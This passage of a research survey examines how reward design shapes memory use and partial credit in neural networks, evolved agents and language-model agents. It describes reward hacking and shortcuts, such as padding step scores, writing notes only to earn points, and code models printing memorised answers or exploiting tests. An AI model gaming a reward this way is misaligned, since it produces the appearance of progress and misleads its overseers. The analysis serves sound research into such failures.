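| remembers the first signal, but wrongly on a tenth of trips, and turns left after A | 70% | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| remembers the first signal perfectly and turns left after A | 75% | 1 | 0.31 |
| remembers both signals, always turns right | 75% | 2 | 0.81 |
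| remembers only whether the signals were A and X, and goes to the reward | 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Ollion and colleagues used multi-objective selection, which keeps the two scores separate. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The agent with an unreliable memory has a higher R and a lower task score than the one that always turns right, so neither dominates the other and both can survive. An agent that remembers one signal perfectly finds the reward only as often as the agent that always turns right, but dominates it because its R is higher. Multi-objective selection therefore rewards stepping stones that the task score alone did not.

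Multiplying the two scores can give a different result. If R measures the signals, the agent that remembers both signals but ignores them scores 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which beats the 0.81 of the agent that always finds the reward. If R measures only the reward's side, the first agent scores 0.61 and the second wins with 0.81. But a designer who defines R this way has already worked out what the agent needs to remember.

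*From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics* (Doncieux, 2014) describes the two outcomes using terms from *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review by Doncieux and Mouret. A process helper makes the search more efficient without changing which solutions are best, while a goal refiner adds a requirement that can change which are best. The memory reward is meant to be a process helper, but it acts as a goal refiner in the multiplied version that counts both signals, because an agent must remember more than the task requires to get the highest score.

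### Rewarding a language model for its notes

The same choice arises for language-model agents that keep an external memory. Typically, a model called the writer turns conversations into stored notes, a retriever finds the notes relevant to a later question, and a reader answers from them. Researchers now train such systems by reinforcement learning, and their rewards differ in how much credit they give for the writing itself.

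*Memory-R1* (2025) trains a memory manager to add, update and delete notes, and an answer agent to use them. It rewards the answer agent for exactly matching the correct answer. MemAgent, which repeatedly rewrites a short note while reading a long document, also bases its reward on the final answer and applies it to everything the model wrote. *Mem-α* (2025) adds separate rewards for the memory operations, including a content reward based on another language model's judgment of whether the notes are valid.

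Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, explain why a model that writes notes learns slowly when only the answer is rewarded. A note from an early session may matter only when someone asks about it much later, and nobody ever asks about most notes. When someone does ask, the one note that supplied the answer gets the same score as dozens of unrelated notes. If the model that reads the notes is also being trained, the answers may improve because it reads better, while the notes stay incomplete.

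| System | What the reward pays for |
|---|---|
| *Memory-R1* | the final answer |
| MemAgent | the final answer, shared by the whole run |
| *Mem-α* | answers, plus the format, compactness and quality of memory operations |
| Hy-Memory | answers that test each part of the notes, minus a penalty for excessive growth |

A reward for answers can still improve memory. *Memory-R1* reports that reinforcement learning made its memory operations more accurate, and that the answer agent gained more from training when the memory manager was stronger. *Learning to Remember* (2026) trains writing and answering together and judges the writing by how useful it is for later questions. Training raised the system's scores by an average of 16.2 points. The trained system scored 13.3 points higher than a version that could only retrieve information at question time, so its work on the notes improved performance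 beyond what retrieval alone achieved.

The clearest evidence for extra memory rewards comes from *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which removed them one at a time:

| Rewards used in training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| all | 66.3 |
| without the reward for compact notes | 61.8 |
| without the check on each memory update | 58.7 |
| without the reward for memory edits that can be executed | 54.0 |

The largest loss came from removing the most basic reward, which is given for valid editing commands. Some of that reward's benefit may come from teaching the model to use the system at all. Fei and colleagues teach this skill beforehand by training their model to imitate a stronger one, because they found reinforcement learning inefficient while the model still produced malformed commands. The *TRUSTMEM* comparison also removes only one memory reward at a time, so it measures what each adds to the others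 but doesn't compare the full set with a reward for answers alone.

Success also depends on more than rewards. In *Memory-R2* (2026), training on progressively longer histories mattered more than any single reward did in *TRUSTMEM*. Without that progression, *Memory-R2*'s answer score fell from 49.7 to 24.1, and its measure of memory failures rose from 6.7% to 46.5%.

### Scoring each step

In *TRUSTMEM*, a verifier checks every memory update for omissions, corrupted facts and invented facts. This is a form of process supervision, which scores the steps of a task as well as, or instead of, its result. Removing the verifier lowered the score most on tests of learning from new examples, from 70.1 to 58.3.

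A process reward model is a separate model trained to score each step of a solution. Researchers developed the method mainly for mathematical reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe two ways of getting the training labels. For the PRM800K dataset, people judged the individual steps. A cheaper method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and uses the share of correct endings as that step's label. Researchers later found that these automatic labels were often worse than human ones, and combined the two.

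The reason to reward the mechanism itself is that models now produce long outputs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a setup in which software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. With one reward at the end, a wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same blame as the dozens of correct actions after it.

Adding step scores together, the obvious way to combine them, rewards padding. Suppose a sound solution has three steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 2.7. Another solution has two such steps and a serious error that scores 0.1, for a total of 1.9. If the model adds ten harmless restatements at 0.9 each to the flawed solution, its total rises to 10.9, about four times that of the sound one. Training on these totals teaches the model to write more.

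Averaging removes the reward for length alone but still lets padding hide the error. The flawed solution averages 0.63 without the restatements and 0.84 with them. Scoring each solution by its worst step instead gives the flawed one 0.1, however much padding its writer adds, and the sound one 0.9. This also suits proofs, since one false step can invalidate the rest.

However, the minimum is very sensitive to the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer wrongly marks down 5% of sound steps, a correct 20-step solution has a 64% chance of having at least one step wrongly marked down. For a three-step solution the chance is 14%, so the model can score higher by compressing its reasoning or leaving out steps that it ought to show. Rewarding only new progress, as Fu and colleagues do with their reasoning points, also avoids padding, since a restatement reaches no new point.

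*TRUSTMEM* relies less on exact scores by having the verifier rank alternative updates to the same notes. This raised the score on the tests of learning from new examples to 70.1, from 57.6 when training used the verifier's scores directly as rewards. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) instead trains the scorer more, first on evidence and then on comparisons between whole runs. Its performance fell when the researchers removed these stages.

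### Empty use

The main objection to rewarding a mechanism is that a system can learn to use it just to earn the reward. If each write to memory earns a point, the best policy is to write constantly. If each search earns a point, the agent should search even when it already has the answer. Such a reward replaces one problem with another, because the system can earn points for memory use that doesn't improve its answers.

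R has this problem too. Schossau and colleagues point out that an agent may represent an approaching threat and still fail to respond to it. They consider this independence from performance necessary, because a measure that only tracked performance would add nothing to the task score. But it also means that R can reward useless memories as well as unfinished ones.

Usage statistics can't show whether the memory helped. In *Learning to Remember*, the trained agent consulted its structured memory in all 952 recorded runs on one test, but an agent that had learned to open its memory and ignore the contents would have the same record. The 13.3-point advantage over the version without memory upkeep does suggest that the memory was useful.

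*MemHarness* (2026) varied the information that accompanied an agent's memories. The agent retrieves memories of earlier tasks, each with the situation it came from, and adopts, adapts or rejects them. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded 85.2% of the time with the correct source situations, 84.3% with randomly chosen ones and 80.0% with none. Most of the benefit therefore remained even when the situations were wrong.

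The agent did respond to some content. When a small factual edit made a memory no longer match its situation, the rejection rate rose from 0.6% to 6.4% in ALFWorld and from 72.1% to 78.8% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. But in ALFWorld the agent still used 37.3% of the mismatched memories unchanged, compared with 46.0% when they matched.

Fei and colleagues designed their reward to discourage a related shortcut, storing everything. They divide a conversation into chunks of about ten turns. Eight copies of the writer start from the same notes and each process up to five chunks. A fixed model then answers questions using what the retriever finds in each set of notes, and a fixed judge grades the answers. Because only the notes differ, a writer can't earn a higher reward by issuing more commands unless those commands lead to better answers.

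The score for a chunk is

s = p + 2q − 0.3g,

where p is the average grade on questions about that chunk, q measures how much of its information appears in answers that draw on several chunks, and g is a penalty for growth. All three lie between 0 and 1. The penalty starts once the notes grow faster than a set rate and rises steeply, so halfway to the upper limit it is still only 0.18.

Some of the questions behind p are traps about things not worth storing, such as an assistant's generic encouragement. The correct reply to a trap is that the notes contain no such record. A chunk can have up to three ordinary questions and one trap. When a chunk has all four, a writer that stores everything gets at most 0.75 for p, because it fails the trap. A writer that stores nothing gets 0.25, the memoryless baseline of this reward.

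The training data has only 8,599 traps for 57,616 chunks, so at least 85% of chunks have none. On those chunks, a writer that stores everything can score 2.7 out of 3 points if the retriever can still find the right notes. The missing 0.3 can matter, though, because training compares the eight attempts on each chunk and scales the differences between their scores by the spread of those scores.

The trained writer averaged 55.5% across four memory systems, compared with 47.7% for the model before training and 54.6% for Claude Opus 5. It also came first on the one system it had not seen in training. But the gain includes the effect of the earlier imitation stage, and Fei and colleagues did not test the traps, the growth penalty or the credit for individual chunks separately. They also describe a fault that stopped notes from carrying over from one set of chunks to the next. Rewards were still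 nonzero, so they did not reveal on their own that long-term memory was broken.

### Paying only for content that changes the outcome

A stricter reply to the objection is to give credit for a memory operation only if it changes the result. Zhang defines the credit for a write as the average difference in reward between continuing with the write and continuing with another action in its place, such as writing nothing. To measure this, the trainer saves the complete state just before the write and lets the agent continue to the end. It then restores that state, substitutes the other action, and lets the agent continue again, averaging over many such pairs. A pointless note therefore gets zero credit, and a misleading one gets negative credit.

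The replacement has to be specified because a vague note may be better than no note but worse than a precise one. The restored state also has to include everything that affects the outcome. Zhang proves that a text record of what the agent saw and did may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent saves a note only under some hidden condition, and every run succeeds. The record would look the same whether the runs with a note would have failed without it or the other runs would have failed with one.

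Fei and colleagues do not run this test. Their judge checks whether an answer contains facts that came from a particular chunk, so they call the credit "evidence-based rather than counterfactual". The answer model might have produced the same fact without that note, or from a duplicate. Zhang's survey lists several recent methods that estimate credit by comparing what happened with what might have happened. None of the memory comparisons described here shows whether such credit prevents empty use better than a judge does.

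It would also remove part of the appeal of rewarding the mechanism. The copy-task network that writes to the tape but can't read it would again earn nothing for its writing, because changing what it wrote doesn't change its answers. The faint reader outputs 0.6 for ones and 0.4 for zeros, and if the trainer flips a stored bit, its output switches to the other value. Linear closeness would give 0.2 credit for that bit, while the thresholded score would give none.

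Testing cells one at a time also fails when they hold duplicates. If a network stores the same vector in two cells and can read either, erasing one copy changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Shapley values, which some of the methods in Zhang's survey use, address this by averaging an item's contribution over different combinations of the others, which takes many more runs. They still give no credit to the unread tape. A reward for stored information can credit the network for writing to the tape, but it doesn't show whether the network will ever read it.

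## The case for changing the task or the network

A score favours a memory only if a half-built memory scores higher than the best strategy without one. Rewarding stored information changes this comparison by adding a second score. Some designers instead keep the score simple and change the task so that strategies without memory score lower, or change the network so that a working memory is easier to build.

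### Foods that an agent has to learn

Lüders and colleagues evolved Neural Turing Machines on a task in which an agent learns what to eat. Each simulated lifetime lasts three years, and each year has a summer and a winter with four foods each. Two of the four are nutritious and two are poisonous, assigned at random in each lifetime. Every day the agent meets each of the season's foods once. It receives a reward signal for eating nutritious food or refusing poison, and a punishment signal for eating poison or refusing nutritious food. Its fitness is the share of scored decisions it gets right.

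Several rules make shortcuts fail. The foods come in a new order each day, so the agent can't recite a fixed list of answers. An output between 0.3 and 0.7 brings neither reward nor punishment, so an agent can't earn reward by hedging. Seasons vary randomly in length up to five days, because a fixed length would let agents adapt to the schedule.

The first encounter with each food doesn't count, since no agent could know the answer yet. With five-day seasons, a lifetime has 120 decisions, of which eight are first encounters. If those eight counted, a flawless learner would average only 0.97, and lucky guesses would affect which agents reproduced.

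An agent without memory averages 0.5 on new lifetimes, whatever it does. An agent that refuses everything can improve on this score in steps. If it learns to eat one of the lifetime's four nutritious foods, it scores 0.625. With two it scores 0.75, and with all four it scores 1. Every decision is either right or wrong, but a partial memory still beats the baseline because the task consists of separate facts that are each worth remembering.

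### What still slipped through

Some agents never wrote to the tape and instead gave each food a fixed response. Other runs overfitted to the most frequent food associations. To avoid noisy scores, Lüders and colleagues tested every agent on the same 50 random lifetimes throughout evolution. In a sample of that size, a food is typically nutritious in about 22 or 28 lifetimes rather than exactly 25. An agent that always gives each food the response that is right most often in those 50 lifetimes scores about 0.56 on them but only 0.5 on new ones. Other agents solved most lifetimes but failed when the foods came in a particular order over several days.

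A balanced set of lifetimes would have removed the first kind of overfitting. There are six ways to choose two nutritious foods out of four, so 36 lifetimes cover every combination of summer and winter foods. Each food would then be nutritious in exactly half of them, and if the season lengths were balanced too, no instinct could score above 0.5.

Lüders and colleagues did balance their other task, a grid with a hidden platform in one of its four corners. The platform stays put for six rounds and then moves to another corner. They tested every agent on all 12 combinations of first and second corner, so no corner was a better guess than the rest. Seven of ten runs found a perfect solution on a 5×5 grid and five of ten on a 9×9 grid. One successful agent relied on a fixed search order only when it had nothing to remember. It checked the corners in that order until it found the platform, then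 went straight to that corner in later rounds.

### An empty cell within reach

Lüders and colleagues also changed the machine. In the original version, to store something new without overwriting an old memory, the network has to mark the end of the tape, jump to the mark and step past it. They added a default jump, which always keeps one unused cell at the end of the tape, with every value set to 0.5. When the network searches the tape and no cell is similar enough to the search target, the head goes to the unused cell. Once the network writes there, the machine adds a new unused cell.

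The average scores over 30 evolutionary runs were:

| Machine | Training lifetimes | New lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| with the default jump | 0.827 | 0.783 |
| without it | 0.794 | 0.706 |

The difference was statistically significant on new lifetimes but not in training. The new lifetimes also lasted 40 seasons instead of six, so the drop in both rows may not be due to overfitting alone. Even with the default jump, the average was only a little above the 0.75 that an agent would earn by learning two of the four nutritious foods.

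The best network scored 0.988 on new lifetimes. It refused every unfamiliar food. If the food was poisonous, refusing was correct and the network stored nothing. If the food was nutritious, the punishment signal opened the write gate and the network recorded the food in the unused cell. The next time it met that food, it found the record and ate it.

This network wrote only after punishment because recording a correct refusal would not have changed its behaviour. When it met a poisonous food again, its search found no match, the head moved to the unused cell, and the values there made the network refuse. It therefore needed only four useful records for eight foods. Most of the other high-scoring networks also connected the punishment signal to the write gate. These networks combined instinct with memory, so someone who watched only the tape might wrongly conclude that they had learned nothing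 about the poisonous foods.

### Counting steps instead of reading signs

Digital organisms have similarly evolved ways around their designers' plans. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation*, Grabowski (2009) used Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which Lenski and colleagues evolved EQU. Each organism had its own grid with a winding path of food. Its bonus doubled with each new path cell it entered, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling.

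On the simplest paths, a sign at every turn showed which way to go. Each path had only right turns or only left turns. An organism could follow the signs by reflex, but it could not see the end of the path, so the researchers expected it to take at least one step too far, which would halve its bonus.

*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) traces how one population avoided this loss on right-turn paths. The organism counted its steps and turned round just before the path ended. This worked because evolution had used only four paths, two with right turns. When the researchers lengthened one of these, the organism turned round too early. On a longer, unfamiliar right-turn path, it reached the end but failed to reproduce. The count was a kind of memory, but it recorded a fact about the training paths that was useless elsewhere.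 Random path lengths would have made it useless in training too, just as random seasons made a calendar useless.

Grabowski then made paths that required an organism to remember one bit of information. Only the first turn had a sign for left or right, and every later turn had a sign that meant "same as last time". Populations did about as well on these paths as on the fully signposted ones.

The best organism unexpectedly stored the turn direction as its position in its own program. The program had a section for right-turn paths followed by a section for left-turn paths, and a left sign moved the organism from the first to the second. The paths it evolved on had never required a switch from left to right, and the program had no way to return to the first section. On a path with both kinds of turn, the organism could therefore switch from right to left but not back.

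In the next experiment, Grabowski used paths that changed direction at irregular intervals, so organisms had to keep updating the stored bit. The one-way switch no longer worked, and average performance was significantly lower than in the other environments. Removing a shortcut can make the task harder, so that fewer populations solve it. Across these experiments, memory use evolved only when it gave a significant advantage, and organisms often did surprisingly well without it.

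### Removing the shortcut from the task

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, closed a shortcut by restricting what their network could reread. The network had an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. It learned where to move on the tapes through a policy gradient and what to write through ordinary gradient descent.

One task was to output a sequence in reverse. A network that could move both ways along the input tape solved it by going to the end and reading backwards, without using its memory. When Zaremba and Sutskever allowed only forward movement on the input tape, the network learned to write the sequence to its memory tape and read it back in reverse.

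They argue that a perfect solution to the forward-only version must use the external memory. But the controller was an LSTM, whose internal state could have held some of the sequence. On a sorting task, the network did rely heavily on that state and found only an ad hoc method.

The restriction also didn't guarantee that the network would learn to use the memory. Training failed when the task was to repeat a sequence two or three times with a forward-only input tape. In one failed run shown in the paper, the memory head moved at random and the network didn't use the memory's contents. With the right settings, training on the reversal task succeeded at least 80% of the time, but small changes to the settings could make it fail.

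The same network could also avoid the task by producing nothing, because it chose when to produce an output. Its reward for each output was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the correct symbol, which is always negative. An even guess among 40 symbols scored −3.7, while producing nothing scored 0. Zaremba and Sutskever kept this reward formula but forced the network to answer once it had only as many steps left as symbols to produce, so it could no longer score 0 by producing nothing.

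The network also needed a curriculum that started with short sequences. Without one, it could not solve any of the tasks beyond lengths of about five. The curriculum kept some examples of every difficulty throughout training, and it was much less effective without that mixture.

A shortcut can also come from accidental patterns in the data. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (Franke, Niehues and Waibel, 2018) describes one in bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tests of reading and reasoning. In one test, a short text gives the species and colours of several named animals, then asks for the colour of another animal. If Lily is a frog and Bernhard is a yellow frog, Lily is probably yellow.

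A network can often answer correctly by choosing the colour that occurs most often in the text. Among 9,000 training examples, this method gives the correct answer in 3,449 and leaves a choice between two colours in 1,370. In the remaining 4,181, it is no better than guessing among four, so its overall accuracy is about 58%. Several kinds of network stopped improving at roughly 50% accuracy.

Franke and colleagues made a version of the colour test in which the colours and species in each text were all different, so counting didn't help. They trained their best network first on this version along with the other 19 tests, and then on the original data. Its error on the colour test fell from 52.6% to 0.0%.

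The counting shortcut was available again in the second stage, but the network didn't return to it because it had already learned the right method, which scored higher. That method had always scored higher than counting under the original scoring, but the network learned it only after a temporary change in the examples. Some other designs got past counting without the change. The best run of a network called RMN had an error of 0.9% on the original test.

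### Wiring a network towards its tape

The designers in these examples reduced the reward for shortcuts, whereas Merrild and colleagues made the intended mechanism easier to find. Their nine-bit controller has 20 inputs (the start and switch signals, nine bits from outside and nine from the tape) and 23 outputs (nine answer bits, nine bits to write and five tape controls). That allows 460 possible connections, not counting the nodes' constant biases. Copying needs 18 of them to carry the data, one from each outside bit to the matching write bit and one from each tape bit to the matching answer bit.

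Plain NEAT must find these 18 connections one at a time. HyperNEAT's second network uses the nodes' positions, so a single rule can produce all 18 if the positions are right. Merrild and colleagues placed each input bit in line with its write bit and each tape bit in line with its answer bit. They also started some runs with a locality seed, an initial second network that favours connections between nodes in the same position.

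The number of runs out of 20 that found a solution was:

| Bits per vector | Plain NEAT | HyperNEAT | HyperNEAT with locality seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

All three methods used the same closeness score. With nine bits, eight runs succeeded with the seed and none without it, a gap that chance alone would produce about three times in 1,000. HyperNEAT without a seed had the same node layout and still failed, so the seed mattered more than the layout.

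However, the seeded runs did much worse than plain NEAT with three and five bits. The seed makes wide vectors easier because the same rule can connect three pairs of nodes or nine, but the network must still learn to control the write gate and move the head. An indirect encoding may make those individual settings harder to adjust, though Merrild and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Solutions to smaller tasks were an even better starting point. When Merrild and colleagues started the nine-bit task with networks that had already solved the five-bit version, 23 of 24 runs succeeded, after an average of 59 generations. Successful runs that began with the locality seed took about 1,500. As with Zaremba and Sutskever's curriculum, an easier version of the task gave the search a route to a solution that the full version didn't.

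### Making the way round the memory unreliable

Some networks have a working memory from the start but also a route that avoids it. Franke and colleagues studied this in the differentiable neural computer, a successor to the Neural Turing Machine that also learns by gradient descent. Its output is

y = W_h·h + W_μ·μ + b,

where h is the output of the controller, μ is what the machine has just read from memory, and W_h, W_μ and b are learned. The first term is a bypass, because it lets the controller answer without the memory.

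Franke and colleagues trained copies of the same network from different random starting points. In the copies that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on the answers. They suggest that the bypass gives the controller a direct training signal, so it soon learns to answer without the memory. The memory at first returns only noise, so the controller may learn to ignore it.

Their remedy, Bypass Dropout, randomly sets some of the controller's values to zero on their way to the output. It changes the output during training to

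y = W_h·(h ∘ r) + W_μ·μ,

where r is a random vector of ones and zeros, and ∘ multiplies the vectors element by element. They dropped 10% of the values, so a controller with 256 of them lost about 26 at each step. The controller could still send its full output to the memory. Once training ended, the bypass worked normally again.

They tested this on all 20 bAbI tests together, using a version of the machine with a simpler memory:

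| Training method | Average error |
|---|---|
| standard | 17.6% |
| with normalization | 13.6% |
| with Bypass Dropout | 9.7% |
| with both | 6.3% |

Normalization, which keeps the network's internal signals on a steady scale, also helped, so the bypass wasn't the only obstacle. These results are error rates, which don't directly measure memory use. In an example that Franke and colleagues examined, though, the network trained with both methods used its memory most when it had to answer, and its write gate stayed closed for uninformative words such as articles. Dropout can improve networks in other ways too, but here it at least coincided with better use of the memory.

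Zaremba and Sutskever had a different problem. Their controller had to carry every symbol through its own internal state on the way to the memory or the output. They added direct connections from the input to the memory and from both to the output, each with a gate that the controller could open or close. Without these connections, the network couldn't learn to reverse or repeat a sequence. The connection from input to output also allowed symbols to bypass the memory, but this did no harm in the forward-only task because the input head had usually moved past a symbol by the time the network had to output it.

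### Autoencoders that ignore their code

Variational autoencoders can fail in a similar way. An encoder network summarizes each observation x, such as a sentence, in a latent code z, and a decoder network reconstructs the observation from the code. Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes codes that depart from a fixed distribution, which is the same for every observation. Averaged over the data, this penalty is at least as large as the amount of information the code carries about the observation.

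A decoder that produces a sequence one symbol at a time usually receives the correct earlier symbols during training. If it is powerful enough, it can predict the next symbol from those alone. The encoder's code then adds little, and the loss is lowest when the code carries no information. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

Suppose each observation is a random bit repeated ten times. A decoder that sees the earlier bits has to guess only the first, which costs one bit. If the code stores the repeated bit, the decoder has nothing to guess, but the penalty for the code is also one bit. The total cost in each case, with lower being better, is:

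| Training condition | Code ignored | Code used |
|---|---|---|
| decoder sees all earlier bits | 1 | 1 |
| each earlier bit hidden with probability one half | 2 | 1 |
| decoder sees no earlier bits | 10 | 1 |
| all bits visible, penalty at half weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| all bits visible, first bit of information free | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, nothing favours using the code. The next two rows show a common remedy, which is to weaken the decoder by hiding some of the earlier symbols or limiting how far back it can look. Bypass Dropout does much the same to a controller. The fourth row shows one point in a schedule that starts with no penalty and slowly raises it to full weight, so that the decoder can learn to use the code while the penalty is small. When the schedule ends, the two options tie again, but by then the decoder may have no reason to stop using the code. The last row shows a method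 often called free bits, which penalises only information above a set allowance.

The first two remedies leave the final objective unchanged, while free bits changes it. That change can be necessary because an autoencoder with a strong enough decoder can reach the best possible value of its original objective with an empty code, so even a perfect search could leave the code empty. The copy task doesn't have this problem, since only a network with a memory can reach the top score.

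### Whose knowledge the result shows

One objection to built-in wiring is that a successful network shows what its designer knew, not what it learned from the score. Zaremba and Sutskever raise a version of this objection to their own work, calling their direct connections a drawback because they suit tasks that rearrange symbols and wouldn't help with many others.

The objection applies strongly to Merrild and colleagues' work. Besides lining up the bits, they aligned the switch signal with the jump control to encourage the network to jump when the recital begins. That connection is among the first that the locality seed favours. The well-timed jump in their successful network is therefore partly a result of how they laid out the nodes.

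The reply is that evolution still had much to add to the seed wiring. All 20 nine-bit runs began with the seed, and 12 still failed. In one successful run that Merrild and colleagues examined, evolution had added several connections needed to solve the task. An engineer who needs a working memory may also not care where the knowledge came from. Even giving a network a tape builds in an assumption about the solution.

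Designers can also choose how much knowledge of the solution to build in. Bypass Dropout builds in only the belief that the memory is worth using, and the network still has to learn what to store and when. The locality seed goes much further by specifying which bits belong together. The relevant nine-bit results for judging what networks can learn from the closeness score alone are therefore those of plain NEAT and unseeded HyperNEAT, which found no solution in 40 runs.

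## Does a higher partial score mean a program is closer to correct?

Partial credit is a useful guide only if higher-scoring outputs are usually easier to correct. Programs written by language models are good for checking this, because the same tests can provide either partial credit for the fraction passed or a binary reward for passing them all.

Developers have used both all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards. The team behind DeepCoder-14B, an open coding model, rewarded only programs that passed every sampled test within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this keeps the model from learning tricks such as printing memorised answers. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a small reasoning model from Xiaomi, describes a partial-credit reward modelled on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn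 points for subtasks of different difficulty.

### A controlled comparison

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards with all other settings fixed. They trained three language models on 3,521 problems from two public collections. Each run had 768 updates, each using 64 problems with 16 sampled programs per problem.

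All three models were trained with a version of GRPO that divides each program's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One model was also trained with RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average of the other 15 and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows results on 403 new problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

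| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Pass-rate reward barely changed pass@1, except on Qwen3-4B, where pass@1 fell by 2.2 points. It lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons. These differences are small. In the first row's comparison, the model trained with binary reward solved 15 test problems that the model trained with pass-rate reward missed, and missed 8 that the other solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. So the results are better evidence that pass-rate reward doesn't help than that it does harm.

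Partial credit also did not help models solve harder problems, which is its main purpose. On the training set, the same two models had the same outcome on 97% of problems, with 2,650 that both solved and 774 that neither did. Pass-rate reward sped up progress early in GRPO training, but the advantage disappeared.

A lack of signal can't explain this. Among groups whose rewards varied, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, and 47% of the programs in them scored between 0 and 1.

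### Why the updates cancel

Li and colleagues then measured whether this extra signal pushed the model towards correct programs:

1. They took a model from early in pass-rate training and selected problems on which none of its 16 sampled programs passed every test.
2. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write a program that passed every test, and dropped the problems on which it failed. This left 392 problems.
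3. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update based on the 16 failed programs.
4. They measured how much the update changed the log-probability of the correct program.

With binary reward, the change in the correct program's likelihood is exactly zero, because 16 equal rewards produce no update. With pass-rate reward, the changes clustered close to zero. When the researchers added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, training with either reward made the correct program clearly more likely. The measurement can therefore detect progress, although learning from a near copy of the answer is an easy case.

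The algebra shows when an update helps. For a small step of size η, the correct program's log-probability changes by about

Δ ≈ η Σ A_i · k_i,

where A_i is the advantage of program i, and k_i measures how much making that program more likely also makes the correct one more likely. (It plays the part of the shared features in Shang and colleagues' analysis of stalling.) The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If every program had the same k, the sum would be zero too, so the update helps only if programs with higher pass rates tend to have a higher k.

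Here are two invented groups of four programs with the same pass rates, leaving out η and the division by the standard deviation:

| Pass rate | Advantage | k in group 1 | Effect in group 1 | k in group 2 | Effect in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.3 | 1 | +0.3 | 3 | +0.9 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 3 | +0.3 | 3 | +0.3 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 3 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
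| total | 0 | | 0 | | +0.8 |

In group 1, the program with the highest pass rate has little in common with the correct one, and the update does not make the correct program more likely. In group 2, the pass rate predicts k well, and the update makes the correct program more likely.

Li and colleagues made a separate update for each program and found that programs in the same group often pushed the correct one in opposite directions. This is weaker evidence against the pass rate than the near-zero totals are. Group 2 has opposite effects too, because some programs always score below average, and penalising them also lowers the correct program if they resemble it. The researchers acknowledge that a single update can't show how effects build up over many steps.

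### Brute force against a nearly right program

One example shows how a high pass rate can mislead. The task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. If the grid is a single row containing 2, 3, 4 and 5, the answers are 60, 40, 30 and 24.

A brute-force program multiplies all the numbers together, which gives 120, and then divides the product by each number in turn. This works until the grid gets large. With 100,000 nine-digit numbers, the product would have about 900,000 digits, and the program would have to divide that product 100,000 times. The brute-force program in the example passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time.

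Taking remainders before dividing would give wrong answers, though it would keep the numbers small. If the grid contains only 12345 and 7, the product leaves a remainder of 0. Dividing that by 12345 gives 0, but the correct answer for the cell containing 12345 is 7. A fast program avoids division by multiplying the product of everything before a cell by the product of everything after it. For the row above, the products before each cell are 1, 2, 6 and 24, and the products after it are 60, 20, 5 and 1.

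The model would have to replace the brute-force program's method to make it fast enough. Another sampled program had a logical error and a lower pass rate, but Li and colleagues considered it more helpful for finding the right solution. Pass-rate reward reinforced the brute-force program and penalised the other one.

To find out how common such cases are, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one and classify its error. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small change would plausibly fix it. Harmful programs used a different basic algorithm, relied on patterns that happened to fit the tests, or were too slow.

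Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems (57%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage and at least one helpful program had a negative one, so training reinforced a wrong approach and penalised a fixable one.

The first figure also means that the best helpful program scored at least as well in the other 63.5% of cases. The pass rate is therefore an unreliable guide, but higher scores don't generally indicate worse programs. The second figure sounds worse than it is because one program of each kind among 16 is enough to count as a conflict, so even a fairly good ranking could produce many conflicts.

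Both figures depend on labels from a language model whose prompt included each program's pass rate. Li and colleagues repeated the labelling without the pass rates, with stricter instructions, and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The share of problems with a reversed ranking stayed between 29% and 37%, while the share with conflicting advantages ranged from 21.5% to the original 57%. The reversed-ranking result is therefore more dependable, though these checks would not reveal a bias that both judges share.

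### Correcting for easy tests

Perhaps the pass rate misleads because it counts every test equally. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, examined the tests in their training data and found that most were easy. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were ones that over 80% of Qwen3-8B's programs passed. Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

w = e^(−2ρ) / N(ρ),

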